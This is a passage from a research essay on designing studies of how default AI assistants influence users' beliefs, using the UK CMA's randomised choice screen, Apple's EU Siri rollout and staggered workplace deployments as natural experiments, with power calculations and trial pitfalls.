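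The order would be more useful combined with a randomised trial. Until August 2027, a phone with a rival as its default differs from a Gemini phone in both what its assistant can do and the answers it gives. A trial that began after that date would come closer to isolating the effect of the answers, and trials before and after it would show whether equal access weakens the default.

Apple may have created a natural experiment with a larger effect on use by leaving Siri AI out of its new iPhone software in the EU. Researchers could compare iPhone owners inside and outside the EU, using Android owners in the same countries to account for national trends. This would measure the effect of adding an assistant rather than switching the default from one to another. Many iPhone owners in the EU may use ChatGPT anyway, and the comparison would end if Apple released Siri AI there.

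### Britain's choice screen has a lottery in it

In the September 2026 version of its proposals for search choice screens, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) said people should get the choice when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome, and a prompt every year after that. AI assistants could be on the list if they meet technical and security requirements. According to *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026), the screen would show up to 12 services, and people could try a new one for at least a week before committing to it.

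Google would fill the list partly at random, which is useful for research. If 12 or fewer services qualify, all of them would appear in random order. If more qualify, the five most popular would get a place and a random draw would fill the other seven (Rijo, 2026, *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen plan leaves 30 million Android phones out*). With 25 qualifying services, the draw would pick seven of the 20 less popular ones, so each of those would appear on 35% of screens.

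Chance would decide whether Nadia's screen included Perplexity, for example, so researchers could compare people whose screens included it with people whose screens didn't. ChatGPT would probably be among the five most popular assistants, so the draw wouldn't affect whether it appeared. But if the order were random, researchers could compare people who saw ChatGPT at the top with people who saw it at the bottom, much as Martin and Yurukoglu used channel numbers.

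A simpler option is to compare people who set up a phone shortly before the rule takes effect with people who set one up shortly after. That comparison could fail if a popular new phone came out around the same date, because its buyers might differ from everyone else.

All three comparisons concern the default for search. The CMA left the Gemini assistant out of the ruling that allows it to regulate Google's search service. Someone could therefore pick ChatGPT on the choice screen and still get Gemini by holding the power button. According to the CMA's *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary*, a publisher asked whether the screen would work less well as assistants moved from the browser to the device.

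The CMA published companies' responses on October 26. Google opposes putting assistants on the screen, while OpenAI wants broader eligibility, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). DuckDuckGo, a small search company, complains that the five reserved places favour Google and the largest AI companies. It also says about 30 million Android phones already in use would never show the full screen, and that people could dismiss the yearly prompt, which the January version had not allowed. The CMA was still analysing the responses on November 5, according to Wraight's *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (2026). It expects to decide by the end of the year.

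### Why a weak choice screen can't show effects on beliefs

The lottery makes the comparison fair, but the screen may still not change what people use. KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that choice screens and similar remedies, on their own, have failed to change market conditions in Europe. Making people choose also had almost no effect in the search experiment.

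Halving a default's effect on use also halves its expected effect on beliefs, and detecting that smaller effect takes four times as many people. The table starts from the 40,000 people needed when use changes by 37 points. The last row shows the change in use that the economists who ran the search experiment predicted from adding a choice screen to Chrome.

| Change in use | People needed |
|---|---|
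| 37 points | 40,000 |
| 20 points | 140,000 |
| 10 points | 550,000 |
| 1.3 points | 32 million |

Suppose researchers surveyed 40,000 people anyway and estimated that the choice screen had zero effect on beliefs. To estimate the effect on people who changed assistant because of the screen, they would divide the estimate and its standard error by 0.013. A standard error of 0.0046 SD would become 0.35 SD, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.7 to 0.7 SD. That interval would include both zero and an effect almost twice the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation about UBI, so the result would not be evidence that assistants have no effect on beliefs.

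Dividing by such a small number also magnifies other problems. If the screen made people slightly warier of Google and so shifted their answers by 0.002 SD, that shift would appear as a 0.15 SD effect of using a different assistant.

Researchers could still use company records to measure how the screen affects use, because the records cover millions of people. The screen might also have a bigger effect than earlier ones, because the CMA's plan includes a trial period, and people in the search experiment were more likely to keep Bing once they had tried it. Researchers should check the effect on use before paying for a large survey of beliefs.

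### When an employer or university picks the assistant

An institution that gives everyone the same assistant may change use more than a choice screen does. A company creates a natural experiment if it introduces Copilot one department at a time, in an order unrelated to the staff's views. Researchers would compare departments that have Copilot with those still waiting for it.

The order is often not arbitrary, because keen departments tend to volunteer first. New software may also come with training courses or a ban on rival assistants, which could have effects of their own. And people might use a work assistant only for work or, as with the university chatbot described earlier, mostly use ChatGPT anyway.

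Comparing whole universities raises another problem, which is that students at the same university resemble each other. Suppose 40 universities with 1,000 participants each take part, half with assistant A and half with B, and 1% of the variation in opinions (after adjusting for earlier answers) is between universities. The trial would then need

$$1 + (1{,}000 - 1) \times 0.01 \approx 11$$

times as many people as one that assigned assistants to individuals. Adding students at the same 40 universities would hardly help, because they would share the same local differences. A university with too few licences for everyone could avoid this problem by drawing lots among its students. They might still discuss what they read with friends who had the other assistant, which would make the effect look smaller.

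### What could go wrong in a randomised trial?

Researchers should give every participant the same phone and change only the assistant's settings. If some people got iPhones and others got Android phones, the groups would also have different news apps and notifications.

People use several assistants in ordinary life, so the trial can allow participants to do the same, but this makes use harder to measure. Someone with A as the default on their phone may ask it ten questions a week and ask ChatGPT fifty on a laptop. If the trial recorded only phone use, A would look like this person's main source. The program would have to cover all of a participant's devices, or the surveys would have to ask about the rest.

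Assistants will also change during a year-long trial. On May 19, 2026, between the CMA's two consultations on the choice screen, Google moved its conversational search to a new model and redesigned the search box. The CMA cited changes to Google's search as one reason for consulting again. The trial would therefore measure the effect of being given a company's assistant, including any updates, rather than the effect of one model.

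Updates could even help researchers. If an update changed A's answers about nuclear power but not B's, opinions on the subject should begin to shift in the group with A but not in the other. Researchers could use the weekly record of answers to see when A's answers changed, though they would need to survey participants frequently to detect the shift in opinion.

Uneven dropout could ruin a trial that looks for such a small effect. Suppose 81% of the people given A answer the final survey, but only 79% of those given B, because some found B annoying and left. If these extra dropouts were 0.5 SD more opposed to nuclear power than the rest, losing them would create a false difference of about 0.012 SD, nearly the size of the predicted effect. Adjusting for answers to the first survey would remove some of this error. In the eight-week trial, response rates differed by less than half a point between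 groups, but all the groups used what looked like the same assistant. Dropout rates are more likely to differ between groups given different commercial assistants.

Companies hold the best records of use, but academics can't normally see them. Participants could share their chat histories, though people who have asked about sensitive subjects may be the least willing. Under the British proposals, Google would report to the CMA every six months in the first year and annually after that. If the CMA also required Google to record which services each screen showed and what people used afterwards, and let independent researchers link these records to surveys of people who agreed, the researchers could study the lottery without relying on people to remember a screen they saw once.
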